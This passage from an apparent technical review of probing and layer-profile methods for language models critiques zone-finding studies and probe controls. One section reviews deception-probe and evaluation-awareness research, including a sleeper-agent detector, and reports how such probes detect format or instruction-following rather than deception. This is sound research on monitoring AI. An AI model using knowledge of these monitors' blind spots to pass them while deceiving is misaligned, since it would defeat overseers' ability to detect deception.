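Prominence is the peak's height above the higher of its two neighbouring valleys, $\bar{S}$ is the mean separation over all layers, and $N$ is the number of layers. $C$ is the share of the total variance at the peak that lies along the first principal component, with both classes pooled, and $\bar{C}$ is its average over layers. All else being equal, wider zones score higher, and a zone covering the whole model scores twice as high as one covering a quarter of it.

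The middle factor is harder to justify because, as Henry acknowledges, the first principal component of pooled activations may be unrelated to the concept. A zone can therefore score well just because an unrelated direction dominates the variance at its peak.

### Why one concept has several peaks

The companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps*, covered 493 combinations of 17 concepts and 29 models. The algorithm found an average of 2.20 zones per combination. The curve had more than one zone in 380 combinations (77%), and one curve had seven. For causation in OPT-2.7B, which has 32 layers, the curve peaked at layers 1, 4 and 23. The zone around layer 4, at 12% of the model's depth, had the highest score. In GPT-2 XL, the curve for causation had a single peak at layer 25, or 52% of the depth.

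Some of these peaks may be sampling error. If S(l) peaks at about 1 and a tenth of the variance within each class lies along the mean difference, then with 250 independent texts per class, the standard error of S(l) is about 0.03, the same size as the 3% valley that separates two zones. Most shallow valleys may still be real, because errors carry over from layer to layer and pairing reduces them. A permutation test would check this directly, but Henry reports one for the weakest zones in only five of 28 models.

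Uneven variance could also produce extra peaks, because a coordinate that is very large only in the middle layers makes S(l) dip there and leaves a peak on each side.

Henry suggests that shallow peaks come from individual words and deep peaks from the meaning of the whole text. If so, the mean-difference vector at the shallow peak should resemble the embeddings of related words, such as "reliable" or "dubious" for credibility, more than the vector at the deep peak does. But the cosines with these embeddings were about 0.02 at both peaks, with no detectable difference (p = 0.82). This is only weak evidence against the suggestion, because the first few layers may already have transformed the words' embeddings.

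The vectors at shallow and deep peaks point in different directions. Across 34 combinations of concept and model, the average cosine between the two vectors ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 depending on the concept, which corresponds to angles of about 83 to 66 degrees. Henry compares these values with a typical cosine of 0.02 for random vectors and describes the two vectors as candidates for distinct features that separate the same classes.

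That baseline is probably too low, because it assumes that vectors are equally likely to point in any direction. When a few directions account for most of the variance, unrelated vectors tend to share them. If mean-difference vectors are distributed like the overall variance, with participation ratio $r$, two unrelated ones have a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{r}$. Guda measured average ratios of 22 and 4, which give cosines of 0.21 and 0.5. A better baseline would be the cosine between the mean-difference vectors of two different concepts at the same two depths.

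A simpler reason for some similarity is that the residual stream carries the shallow difference forward. If later layers add an orthogonal difference three times as long, the cosine between the shallow and deep vectors is $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$. Added differences between 2.2 and 8.3 times as long would produce Henry's whole range of cosines.

It is unclear whether the direction changes suddenly or gradually. The first version of the study described an abrupt "phase transition" between two encodings. The second version dropped this claim because, in later analysis, the direction's sharpest turns did not reliably coincide with the valleys of S(l).

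The change of direction within a single zone is better established. *Geometric Evolution Maps* compares the mean-difference vectors at the first and last layers of each zone and reports an average cosine of 0.285. To check how much of this difference was estimation error, the paper split the text pairs in half and compared the vectors computed from each half at the same layer. Their average cosine across seven models was 0.970. This check used the peak layer, where the vector is easiest to estimate, so the cosine between halves at a zone's first layer is probably somewhat lower, though it is unlikely to be close to 0.285.

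### What changed between versions

The first version of Henry's study appeared in May 2026. Three months later, the second reported quite different values for several central results.

| Result | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number of zones per concept per model | 3.4 | 2.20 |
| Peak for credibility in GPT-2 XL | Layer 29 (60% of depth) | Layer 45 (94% of depth) |
| Separation at that peak | 1.05 | 1.17 |
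| Cosine between shallow and deep peaks | 0.156 to 0.433 | 0.12 to 0.41 |
| Agreement of concept order across models (median τ) | 0.473 | 0.05 |

Henry attributes the new credibility peak to rebuilding the data with a full 250 pairs per concept. The peak's height rose by only 11%, but its position moved by 16 of the model's 48 layers. The second version also finds a smaller credibility peak at layer 9, but none near layer 29. One possible explanation is that the curve has a long, nearly flat top, so a slight change in the data can move the maximum many layers. A researcher relying on the first version would look for credibility in the middle of the model rather than just below the output, where the second version places it.

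The peaks for other concepts were similarly uncertain. In GPT-2 XL, causation no longer had a second peak near layer 13. Negation has peaks at layers 13 and 19, but their scores (0.44 and 0.41) are so close that calling either one the main peak is arbitrary. Sentiment no longer had two peaks in any of the models Henry used to compare shallow and deep directions.

Henry had predicted that concepts would peak in a consistent order across models, even if the exact depths varied. To test this, Henry ranked seven concepts by depth in each model and compared each ranking with the average over models. The measure of agreement, τ, is the share of the 21 concept pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The original median τ was 0.473, which means that about 15 or 16 pairs agreed. The new median is 0.05, which means that 11 pairs agreed and 10 did not, as would be expected by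 chance. Only 17 of 29 models had a positive τ.

The new analysis takes each concept's depth from its highest-scoring zone. Using the zone with the tallest peak instead raises the median to 0.43. Henry reports the lower figure as the main result because the study officially ranks zones by score, and choosing the more favourable measure afterwards would be hard to defend. The change in definition explains only part of the drop from 0.473, and the published description of the first version is not detailed enough to reproduce that figure.

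The result for the tallest peak is probably more relevant to most readers of layer profiles, since that is the layer they would pick. Henry's separate validation study, which applied the tallest-peak rule to 17 concepts and 28 models, also gives it some support. The median τ was 0.404, and no model had a negative value. Concepts do seem to follow a moderately consistent order by depth, but the order is too loose to predict the depth of a particular concept in a particular model.

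The choice of zone can even determine whether larger models appear to form concepts earlier or later. *Geometric Evolution Maps* compares where zones end in eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Between the smallest and the largest model, the average end of the first zone moves from 63% to 41% of the model's depth, while the average end of the highest-scoring zone moves from 73% to 87%.

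None of the seven predictions that Henry published before the analysis held up at this scale. The data did not support the predicted consistent order, or the predictions that the middle of a zone is the best place to intervene and that shallow peaks reflect words. Wider zones were linked to more abstract concepts, but Henry treated this result as exploratory because it rested on only six concepts. A comparison of model families with model sizes was too small to settle which determines the number of peaks. Another prediction could not be tested because it assumed a single peak. Henry deferred the prediction about whether concepts align across models at matching depths, which the first version had called supported. The larger validation study rates three of the seven as partially supported.

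### Later layers or settled directions

The mean-difference vector is still turning at the peak, so it might be better to use a later layer, where the turning has stopped. *Geometric Evolution Maps* tests this with the "handoff layer", the first layer after a zone ends. Despite the layer's name, the method chooses it from the zone boundary alone, without detecting where the turning stops.

In each trial, the experiment removes a concept's direction from the residual stream. If $u$ is the mean-difference vector scaled to length 1, every activation $h$ at the chosen layer becomes

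$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u .$$

One run performs the removal at the handoff layer of every zone, and another at the peak of every zone. The experiment then measures how much separation between the classes remains at the model's last layer. Removal at the handoff layers left less separation than removal at the peaks in 341 of 493 trials (69.2%). The advantage was also statistically significant when each model counted once (p = 0.001), although eight of the 29 models did not show it for most concepts.

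However, a handoff layer is almost always deeper than the peak, and removing a direction later gives the model fewer layers in which to rebuild it. To control for depth, the first version of the paper compared handoff layers with another layer at a similar depth. On the current data, that comparison favours the handoff in 94.5% of trials, with an average advantage of 41.9 percentage points. But the comparison was unfair, because it removed the direction at an average of 2.57 handoff layers and at only one control layer, whose depth was matched to the shallowest handoff. The control layer was at 36% of the model's depth on average, while the deepest handoff was at 96%.

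The second version gives every handoff layer its own control, so the two groups have equal numbers of layers at nearly equal depths. The handoff won in 263 of 493 trials (53.3%), which is indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.456). The paper repeats the analysis with different models excluded and with two statistical tests, and only one of the eight combinations is significant at the 5% level. The paper concludes that the original advantage was mostly an effect of depth.

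This conclusion does not account for how close the control layer is to the handoff layer. When a zone ends before the last layer, the method uses the closest available layer beyond the handoff, which is normally the next one. If the direction has settled by the handoff layer, it has probably settled one layer later too. When a zone ends at the last layer, the control comes from just inside the zone because no later layer exists. The test therefore shows that the handoff layer is no better than its neighbour, which rules out treating that exact layer as special. It cannot compare a settled and an unsettled direction at the same depth, because a concept has only one mean-difference vector at each layer of a model.

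A comparison with random layers was more favourable but uneven. Across 13 models, removal at the handoff did better than removal at a randomly placed window of the same width in 76.5% of cases. In three of the models, two from the Qwen family and the smallest GPT-2, it failed to do better in most cases. Only 18.6% of individual cases were significant at the 5% level.

### The circularity in the test

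Henry concedes that removing a direction and measuring the remaining separation is a partly circular test of whether a zone matters to the model. S(l) measures the distance between the two class means, and the intervention removes exactly the direction that joins them.

In the film-review example from the first section, the class means were (4, 1) and (1, 2). Removing the component along their difference moves both means to (0.7, 2.1), so the separation is zero. This would happen at any layer, for any two sets of texts, including two random halves of the same set. The only informative part is how much separation later layers restore by the end of the model.

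Comparisons between peaks and other layers are partly circular in a second way. Henry's validation study found that removal reduced separation by at least 20 percentage points at 98% of the weakest zones, compared with 28% of layers far from any peak. Some gap was to be expected, because the study chose the first group for its locally high separation and the second for its distance from such layers. The ratio of the two percentages also depends heavily on the threshold, rising from about 1.7 at 5 points to about 20 at 50 points.

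Testing the model's predictions avoids this circularity because it does not use separation as the outcome. In a small pilot, removing a concept's direction at the peak layer changed next-token predictions no more reliably than removing it at a matched control layer. Henry therefore claims evidence for the peaks only as features of the activations' geometry, not yet of the model's behaviour.

### Different texts, different peaks

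A single model, Claude, wrote all the texts for the seven concepts, so the peaks might reflect how it portrays credibility or causation. Henry's validation study checked this in four models by replacing the original pairs with a pool of about 1,400 pairs from 14 language models. The broad categories of concept stayed in the same order, but the peaks of individual concepts moved by a median of 9.4 percentage points of depth, which is about three layers in a 32-layer model and four or five in a 48-layer model. The new pool was also larger, so some of the movement may come from sampling error rather than the change in wording.

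A shift of this size matters little for a claim that a concept is easiest to read in the upper half of a model, but it is enough to undermine a claim about a particular layer and any attempt to identify the attention or feed-forward block responsible.

Texts can also represent a different concept from their label. For *Geometric Evolution Maps*, 31 people rated a sample of the newer pairs. At least 76% of ratings supported the intended contrast for 14 of the 17 concepts, but for moral valence none of the ten sampled pairs passed. The texts that should have lacked moral content described something morally bad. The curve therefore shows where a model separates good from bad, which may not be where it separates moral questions from other subjects. High probe accuracy would not reveal the mistake, since a probe can also be accurate at separating good from bad.

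Another concept, exfiltration (the unauthorised removal of data), originally had its labels swapped in about 72% of pairs. If the swapped pairs were typical, the mean-difference vector would have been 0.28 − 0.72 = −0.44 times its true value. The vector would have been reversed and less than half its correct length, but its profile could still have had a plausible peak. The August version uses corrected labels.

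The handoff layer can depend on which pairs from a set are used to find it. When the companion paper split the pairs in half and found the layer from each half, the two results matched in only 55.2% of 134 cases. The share of cases in which the handoff did better than the peak fell only from 84.3% to 83.6% when the layer was chosen on one half and measured on the other. This suggests that the method finds a useful range of layers and that the exact choice within it matters little.

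Results for individual models can also change when the experiment is repeated. In Pythia-160M, the handoff beat the peak for 59% of concepts in the first version and 29% in the second, although both used 250 pairs per concept. The paper does not explain the difference, because the new run overwrote the old files.

Published studies that disagree about a concept's location usually differ in several such ways at once. The two emotion studies in the first section, for example, used different texts and different readouts. Finding out whether the models themselves differ would require running both sets of texts through each model with the same readout.

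## Controlled tests of probe accuracy

Two studies can agree on where a concept is most readable and both be wrong for the same reason. A probe may score well at a layer because it has memorised words, because the words alone predict the label, or because the two sets of texts differ in format. Researchers have developed controls for each problem. These controls help to show what information a probe relies on, but showing whether the model uses that information takes an intervention, as Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decodability is Not Causality*.

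### Random labels for words

A probe could label "dog" as a noun by reading grammatical information from the word's activation, or by recognising the word and recalling its label from training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve by memorising. They gave each distinct word one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept it fixed across sentences, so a probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag. They define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

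On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, so it mostly helped the probe to memorise.

Earlier studies had found part of speech easier to read in ELMo's first layer than in its second. The linear probe's accuracy also fell, from 97.2% in the first layer to 96.6% in the second, but its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to recognise in the first layer, which is closer to the embeddings, and that this helps the probe guess the tag. They leave open which layer represents part of speech better.

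The whole gain in selectivity comes from a 6.0-point drop in accuracy on the random task. A layer can therefore become more selective just by losing information about word identity, without representing grammar any better. On another task, finding which word each word depends on grammatically, the simplest probe was instead slightly less selective on the second layer (6.2 against 6.7).

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags comes from the probe alone. Its probe scored 74.48% on them. By that measure it would be the least selective probe compared, but other tests suggested the opposite. Each word always gets the same random tag, so a probe can predict the tag from the word identity encoded in the activations. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the activations and the probe. In newer models, *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large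 Language Models* (2026) found that word identity was very easy to read in the earliest layers and that the influence of wording rose and fell after that, so selectivity may also vary across layers.

### Counting the effort as well as the errors

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how hard a probe has to work for its accuracy. They treat probing as data compression. Two people have the same activations, but only one of them has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits the first $n$ labels without using the activations. Both people then train the same probe on those examples and use its predictions to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. With $K$ possible labels and $J$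 blocks, the total is

$$L = n\log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{J}\;\sum_{m\in B_j}\log_2\frac{1}{q_j(m)},$$

where $B_j$ is the $j$-th block and $q_j(m)$ is the probability that the probe trained on all earlier blocks gives to the correct label of example $m$.

Suppose 400 texts fall into two classes, and the first 100 labels take one bit each to encode. At one layer, the probe trained on those 100 texts gives the right label a probability of 0.95, so the other 300 labels take about 22 bits. At another layer, the probe reaches only 0.7 after 100 texts and needs 200 to reach 0.95, so the remaining labels take about 66 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but encoding all the labels takes about 122 bits at the first layer and 166 at the second.

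Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Selectivity | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 93.7% | 96.3% | −2.6 | 173 kbits | 302 kbits |
| Layer 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 5.6 | 96 kbits | 515 kbits |
| Layer 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 7.9 | 115 kbits | 717 kbits |

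On the embeddings, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to encode. Code length was also more stable than accuracy across random seeds. With one seed, accuracy was higher on layer 1 than on layer 2 (97.48% to 97.31%), and with another it was higher on layer 2 (97.48% to 97.38%). Code length clearly separated the layers with all five seeds.

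Selectivity and code length give different results for which layer is better, even though they come from the same probe and data. Layer 1 does better on code length because recognising the word shortens the code needed to send the tag, but this also lowers its selectivity. The appropriate measure depends on whether information about the word itself should count as part of the concept.

Code length does not expose confounds. If every text in one class ends with a question mark, a probe learns the rule from a few examples and the code is very short. Code length may also depend on the scale of the activations, as the accuracy of a penalised probe does, so it is safer to standardise the activations at each layer. The method remains in use, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

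### What the words already give away

A simpler control is to train the probe on the embeddings, before any layer has run. Leung (2026) did this in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, using Gemma 3 1B and fixed templates containing positive or negative adjectives. The probe received the average activation over all tokens, and none of the sentiment words in the 48 test prompts appeared in the 144 training prompts. Accuracy was 100% on the embeddings and stayed at 100% through most of the model's 26 layers.

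Holding out the words did not help, because words with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so a probe trained on "wonderful" also recognises "glorious". The flat curve shows that sentiment is readable at every depth, but not where, or whether, the model processes it.

Leung then added negation, so that "not terrible" counted as positive and "not wonderful" as negative. A linear probe cannot read such a label from averaged embeddings, as the earlier example of "not bad" and "not good" showed, and its accuracy on them was exactly 50%. Accuracy was between 56% and 64% in layers 1 to 3, rose to 73%, 88%, 97% and 98% over the next four layers, and reached 100% at layer 8. The layers must have somehow combined the words to make this label readable. But with only 64 test prompts, layers 6 and 8 differ by just two prompts, so naming layer 8 as the best would be arbitrary.

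The baseline must cover every token that could have contributed information. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes for ambition on pairs of short texts with matching sentence structures. In Llama-3-8B, a probe on the last token's embedding scored about 50%, as expected from a single word or punctuation mark, while last-token probes at every later layer scored well above that. Attention may have brought in information from earlier words that already distinguished the texts, so the low baseline does not show that the layers built the distinction. A probe on the average embedding of all the tokens, like Leung's, would test for this.

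Subtracting the embedding's score from each layer's score can also mislead, because a later layer may lose some of what the embedding held while adding something new. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this by giving the probe both. If $B$ is the embedding and $h_l$ the activation at layer $l$, the layer's contribution is

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;\,h_l]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;\,0]),$$

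where $[B;\,h_l]$ joins the two vectors end to end and the second probe receives zeros in place of the activation. The layer loses nothing for having dropped information that $B$ already supplies.

In ELMo, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information at layer 1 and 0.16 at layer 2. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, halving the drop between layers. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer variant of BERT, the apparent decline of part-of-speech information in later layers came entirely from information already in the embedding, while the information the layers had added persisted. Conditioning on the embedding did not change the trends for named entities or sentiment.

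These results are for older models, but the method applies to any transformer. It has three weaknesses. If the embeddings already predict the label perfectly, as in Leung's first experiment, every layer's measured contribution is zero, whatever the layer does. A layer can also get credit for information that is not about the concept. If the embedding holds the concept mixed with the topic, and the layer holds only the topic, the probe can subtract the topic and become more accurate. Joining the vectors also doubles the number of weights in the probe, which is a drawback when there are only a few hundred texts.

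### Networks with random weights

Probes often do well on untrained networks. Random matrices roughly preserve the distances between vectors, so words with similar embeddings remain similar after random layers. In a transformer, the skip connections also carry the embeddings forward unchanged, and random layers mix in information from other positions, which gives the probe some context. Even if the embeddings are random, each word still has its own vector, so the average over a text is a noisy record of which words it contains. This may explain why, in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a simple probe could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from a fully randomised BERT.

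Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained embeddings and replaced the weights above them with random ones. Part-of-speech accuracy was 91.3% on the embeddings, 95.7% on the first random layer and 97.8% on the first trained layer, so random mixing of context accounted for about two thirds of the improvement. For labelling phrases, the three accuracies were 75.9%, 77.6% and 86.4%, and random mixing accounted for only a sixth of the improvement. Accuracy was almost the same on both random layers, so accuracy that jumps at the first layer and then stays flat is weak evidence that the model learned anything.

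Recent work still uses this control. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) ran the same search for readable features on trained and randomly initialised versions of three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. The trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84 and the randomised ones 0.60 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. The paper attributes the randomised models' above-chance scores to similarity between embeddings. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to split the activations of Pythia models into many candidate features, and found that standard interpretability scores were similar for trained and randomised models.

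Randomising only the layers tests what they have learned beyond the embeddings, while randomising the whole model tests what the architecture and the probe can achieve when the model has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests re-randomising one block or applying a random rotation to the activations. A rotation is no use as a baseline for S(l), because it preserves lengths, and it doesn't change an ordinary linear probe's accuracy either.

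A layer may have learned something even if a probe scores no higher on it than on an untrained network. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, a linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network built on the same embeddings. But selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network, which suggests that the probe relied less on word identity in the trained layer.

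### Texts that differ in more than the concept

An embedding baseline and an untrained network are not enough as controls if the labels coincide with some other property of the texts. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one for deductive reasoning, one for inductive and one for abductive (inferring the best explanation). The accuracy of a probe on the last prompt token rose steadily from near chance in early layers to 100% at layer 32 of 40.

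A rise from chance at the last token shows that the layers brought in some information that distinguishes the classes. The model could be gradually computing what kind of reasoning a question requires. But each kind came from a different benchmark, so a probe that detected the benchmark from its vocabulary or layout would be equally accurate. The curve has much the same shape as Leung's curve for negated sentiment.

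To separate format from reasoning, Sahoo and colleagues predicted each activation from the benchmark, number of answer options and response length. They subtracted the prediction from the activation and trained a new probe on the remainder. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance, and they concluded that format explained the entire separation.

That conclusion is too strong. Since benchmark and reasoning type coincide exactly, subtracting what the benchmark predicts removes almost all of the difference between the class averages. A linear probe would then fail even if the model represented reasoning type perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the step may remove genuine signal. The experiment shows that the original 100% accuracy is not evidence of a reasoning-type representation, but it does not rule one out.

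Their test of a single format feature is also puzzling. A classifier given only the number of options scored 33.3%. They describe this as partial separation, but it is chance level for three question types. Only the abductive questions had two options, so a working classifier should have reached 67% by identifying those and guessing between the other two types.

A better approach is to vary the format and the concept independently. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) did this for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Earlier evidence came partly from mean-difference vectors. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) computed one for each of 80 layers and six datasets, and compared them with random directions and with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens. *Evaluation Awareness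 Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied the same approach to models of different sizes. Comparisons with random directions and simple rules do not rule out the possibility that the vectors detect the broader format of a benchmark question.

Devbunova trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with benchmark questions as the test class and real user requests as the ordinary class, matching the two for length. The probes then classified user requests rewritten as benchmark questions, and opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, which stood in for tests in a casual format. Devbunova also trained a second set of probes on all four kinds of prompt. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests at layer 24.

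| Prompts | Trained on two kinds | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| User requests in casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first probe detected format. Rewriting user requests in an academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect on it. It classified 94.3% to 94.6% of reformatted requests as tests in the layers reported between 8 and 31. An error this uniform across layers would not give a layer profile an unusual shape.

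All the casual tests came from one dialogue dataset, and all the user requests, reformatted or not, came from another source, so the second probe may have succeeded by learning to recognise the sources. Testing it on a casual evaluation dataset that it wasn't trained on would help to settle this.

Deception probes have similar problems. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected truthful answers that models gave as ordinary assistants, and false answers that they gave while playing characters such as a flat-earther. In Llama 3.3 70B, one earlier probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.862 and another with 0.901. When both kinds of answer came after the same instruction to play the character, the figures fell to 0.438 and 0.328, below chance. The AUROC of a yes-or-no detector like the one MacDiarmid and colleagues used on sleeper agents,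 built here from a single contrast pair, fell from 0.549 to 0.325.

They also built questions in which the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false one obeyed it. All but one of the earlier probes scored the false answers as more truthful, with AUROCs from 0.032 to 0.393. The exception ranked answers backwards on some other tests. Many of these probes therefore seem to detect compliance with instructions as much as truth, and a layer profile made with them could peak where compliance is easiest to detect. A new probe, trained on examples in which the model was told to answer wrongly, scored 0.976 under the shared instruction. One of the earlier probes passed all the confound tests on Gemma 4 but scored only 0.171 under the shared instruction, so some confounds probably remain unidentified.

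Other results suggest that probe performance depends on the training texts. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the choice of instructions used to elicit honest and deceptive examples explained 70.6% of the variance in probe performance. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) found that a probe restricted to 8 to 15 principal components of its training data could detect a new kind of deception nearly as well as a probe trained on that kind. The activations therefore contained the useful signal, but finding the right components required labelled examples of the new kind.

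### Permuted labels and held-out groups

Current studies often check a probe by retraining it on shuffled labels. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answers to four-option questions with 87.98% accuracy, compared with 28.24% for the same kind of probe trained on random labels. Both figures are for the best layer, and the highest of many chance-level scores usually exceeds the 25% expected from guessing.

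A permutation test can account for this. The researcher shuffles the labels, uses the same shuffle at every layer, records the highest accuracy at any layer, and repeats this many times. If $k$ of $B$ shuffles equal or exceed the real maximum, the p-value is $(k+1)/(B+1)$. Twenty shuffles are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05. For matched pairs, the shuffle should swap labels only within each pair to preserve the pairing.

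Shuffling the labels of whole texts is a different control from Hewitt and Liang's random tags for words. A word's random tag is the same in training and test sentences, so a probe can learn it, whereas shuffled text labels have no pattern that carries over to new texts. Held-out accuracy on shuffled labels should therefore stay near chance at every layer, and subtracting it from real accuracy adds mostly noise. In Leung's first experiment, selectivity calculated this way peaked at 0.73 at layer 3, where real accuracy was 1.00. The shuffled probe must have scored 0.27 there, far below the expected 0.5, so the peak came from chance variation in the control.

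Permutation tests also don't control for confounds, because shuffling the labels breaks their link to the format as well as to the concept. Sahoo and colleagues' probe passed a permutation test with p < 0.0002.

Splitting the data by group gives better protection. If texts about the same topic or from the same template fall on both sides of the split, a probe can succeed by recognising their shared features. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) keeps all trials that use the same passage in one cross-validation fold, and in another experiment draws training and test sentences from separate pools. For the film-review texts, splitting by group would mean holding out whole templates as well as adjectives. This method still fails if every group contains the confound.

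### Why the top of a flat curve means little

Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 98% at every layer from 10 to 30, and the test set has 200 texts. The standard error at each layer is about one percentage point, so at least one of the 21 layers will probably score 99% or more by chance, and it could be any of them. These chance variations can also form a smooth bump across layers, as chance differences between averages do.

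When several layers tie, the tie-breaking rule determines which one is selected. Von Klinski and colleagues normally took the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on validation data. For two of the older probes, this would have selected layers 4 and 5 of an 80-layer model. For these probes, they instead chose the layer by performance on a separate role-play dataset, which gave layers 22 and 36. The training examples for at least one of the two differed in whether the instruction was to be honest or dishonest, a difference that may be readable within the first few layers.

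A bootstrap estimates how uncertain the peak's position is. The researcher resamples the texts with replacement, recomputes the whole profile, records the layer where it peaks, and repeats this several hundred times. If 95% of the peaks fall between layers 11 and 29, the researcher should report that range. The resampling should draw whole topics or templates and keep all copies of a text on the same side of the train–test split, since otherwise the probe is tested on texts it was trained on.

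Another option is to summarise the entire curve. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reports the peak alongside a centre of mass, the average layer number weighted by accuracy:

$$\mathrm{CoM} = \frac{\sum_l l\,a_l}{\sum_l a_l}.$$

The centre of mass of the accuracy curve is more stable than the peak, but it barely responds to where a concept becomes readable. Suppose accuracy in a 32-layer model, with layers numbered from 0, jumps from 50% to 100% at a single layer. The centre of mass is 17.2 if the jump is at layer 8, 18.2 if it is at layer 16 and 17.9 if it is at layer 24, because chance-level accuracy in the early layers counts towards the average. Subtracting the 50% first gives 19.5, 23.5 and 27.5, which puts the three curves in the right order but does not locate the jumps. The first layer at which accuracy comes within a set distance of its maximum would give 8,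 16 and 24 directly.

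## Contrasts that separate a concept from the model's next output

The confounds described so far come from the texts. Even two well-matched sets of texts can lead the model to write different words next, and the resulting difference in activations usually grows in the last layers. The mean difference can therefore peak near the output, whatever concept the researcher meant to measure.

### How the next word gets into a mean difference

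The film reviews end in "This movie is". Suppose that the score for "great" is 4 points above the score for "terrible" after an average positive review, and 4 points below it after an average negative one. Each score is the dot product of the token's unembedding vector with the normalised final activation. If $\tilde\Delta$ is the mean difference between the classes in those normalised activations, then

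$$(u_{\text{great}} - u_{\text{terrible}})\cdot\tilde\Delta = 4-(-4) = 8.$$

The mean difference must therefore point partly along $u_{\text{great}} - u_{\text{terrible}}$. If that vector has length 2, the component of $\tilde\Delta$ along it has length 4, so the difference norm is at least 4.

The calculation doesn't depend on why the model assigns one word a higher probability than another. Suppose a researcher builds one contrast from true and false statements about cities and another from correct and incorrect sums, and the model outputs "True" or "False" for both. The mean differences in late layers then both contain a component along $u_{\text{True}} - u_{\text{False}}$. The two vectors can therefore be similar even if the model computes the answers for cities and sums in unrelated ways.

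Before the last layer, no equation guarantees this, but the blocks build up the prediction over several layers. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, measured this buildup in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used a tuned lens, which applies a linear map to each layer's activations before the unembedding. The map is trained so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The directions the map responds to most strongly change quickly in early layers, stay stable in the middle, and change again near the end.

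The final phase took up 21% of the layers on average, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. In this phase, the layers' updates became up to ten times larger, and in seven of the eight models they concentrated on fewer directions. The logit lens ranked the model's eventual prediction first at 3 to 10% of positions in the middle phase and at 30 to 50% in the final phase.

The tuned lens recovered the prediction much earlier, at a fifth to a third of positions after the first layer and at 56% in the middle phase. Some of the early success probably comes from common word pairs, since a lens can learn that "States" often follows "United" even when the model has done little computation. Still, the next word is partly readable long before the last layers, in a form that the logit lens mostly misses.

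At the last layer, a concept cannot be fully separate from the output. If two texts give every token the same probability, their scores differ by at most a constant that is the same for every token. Vocabularies have many more tokens than activations have coordinates, so the two normalised activations must then normally be identical, or differ only along a direction that shifts all scores equally. Any concept readable after the final normalisation therefore affects some token's score, though perhaps only for very unlikely tokens.

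### Reading the contrast one token earlier

One remedy is to measure at a position where both classes lead to the same next word. In *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi (2026) subtracts one prompt's activations from another's and applies the unembedding to the difference, mostly in Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters, 32 layers). This amounts to applying the logit lens to a mean-difference vector computed from a single pair of prompts.

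One pair of prompts begins "The capital of Japan" and "The currency of Japan". At "Japan", the model predicts "is" as the next word in both prompts. In late layers, the difference favours words such as "capitals", "city" and "location" on one side and "currencies", "denomination" and "pegged" on the other, so it reflects which relation the prompt is about. One token later, at "is", the predictions diverge, and the difference favours "Tokyo", "London" and "Paris" on one side and "yen", "dollar" and "yuan" on the other. A researcher who recorded only the second position would get a contrast between possible answers and might mistake it for the representation of the relation.

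Two prompts with the same top prediction can still differ in the probabilities of many unlikely continuations. For example, after "The currency of Japan", the model may give a small probability to a comma followed by the currency's name. Comparing the full next-token probabilities of the two classes would show how large these remaining differences are.

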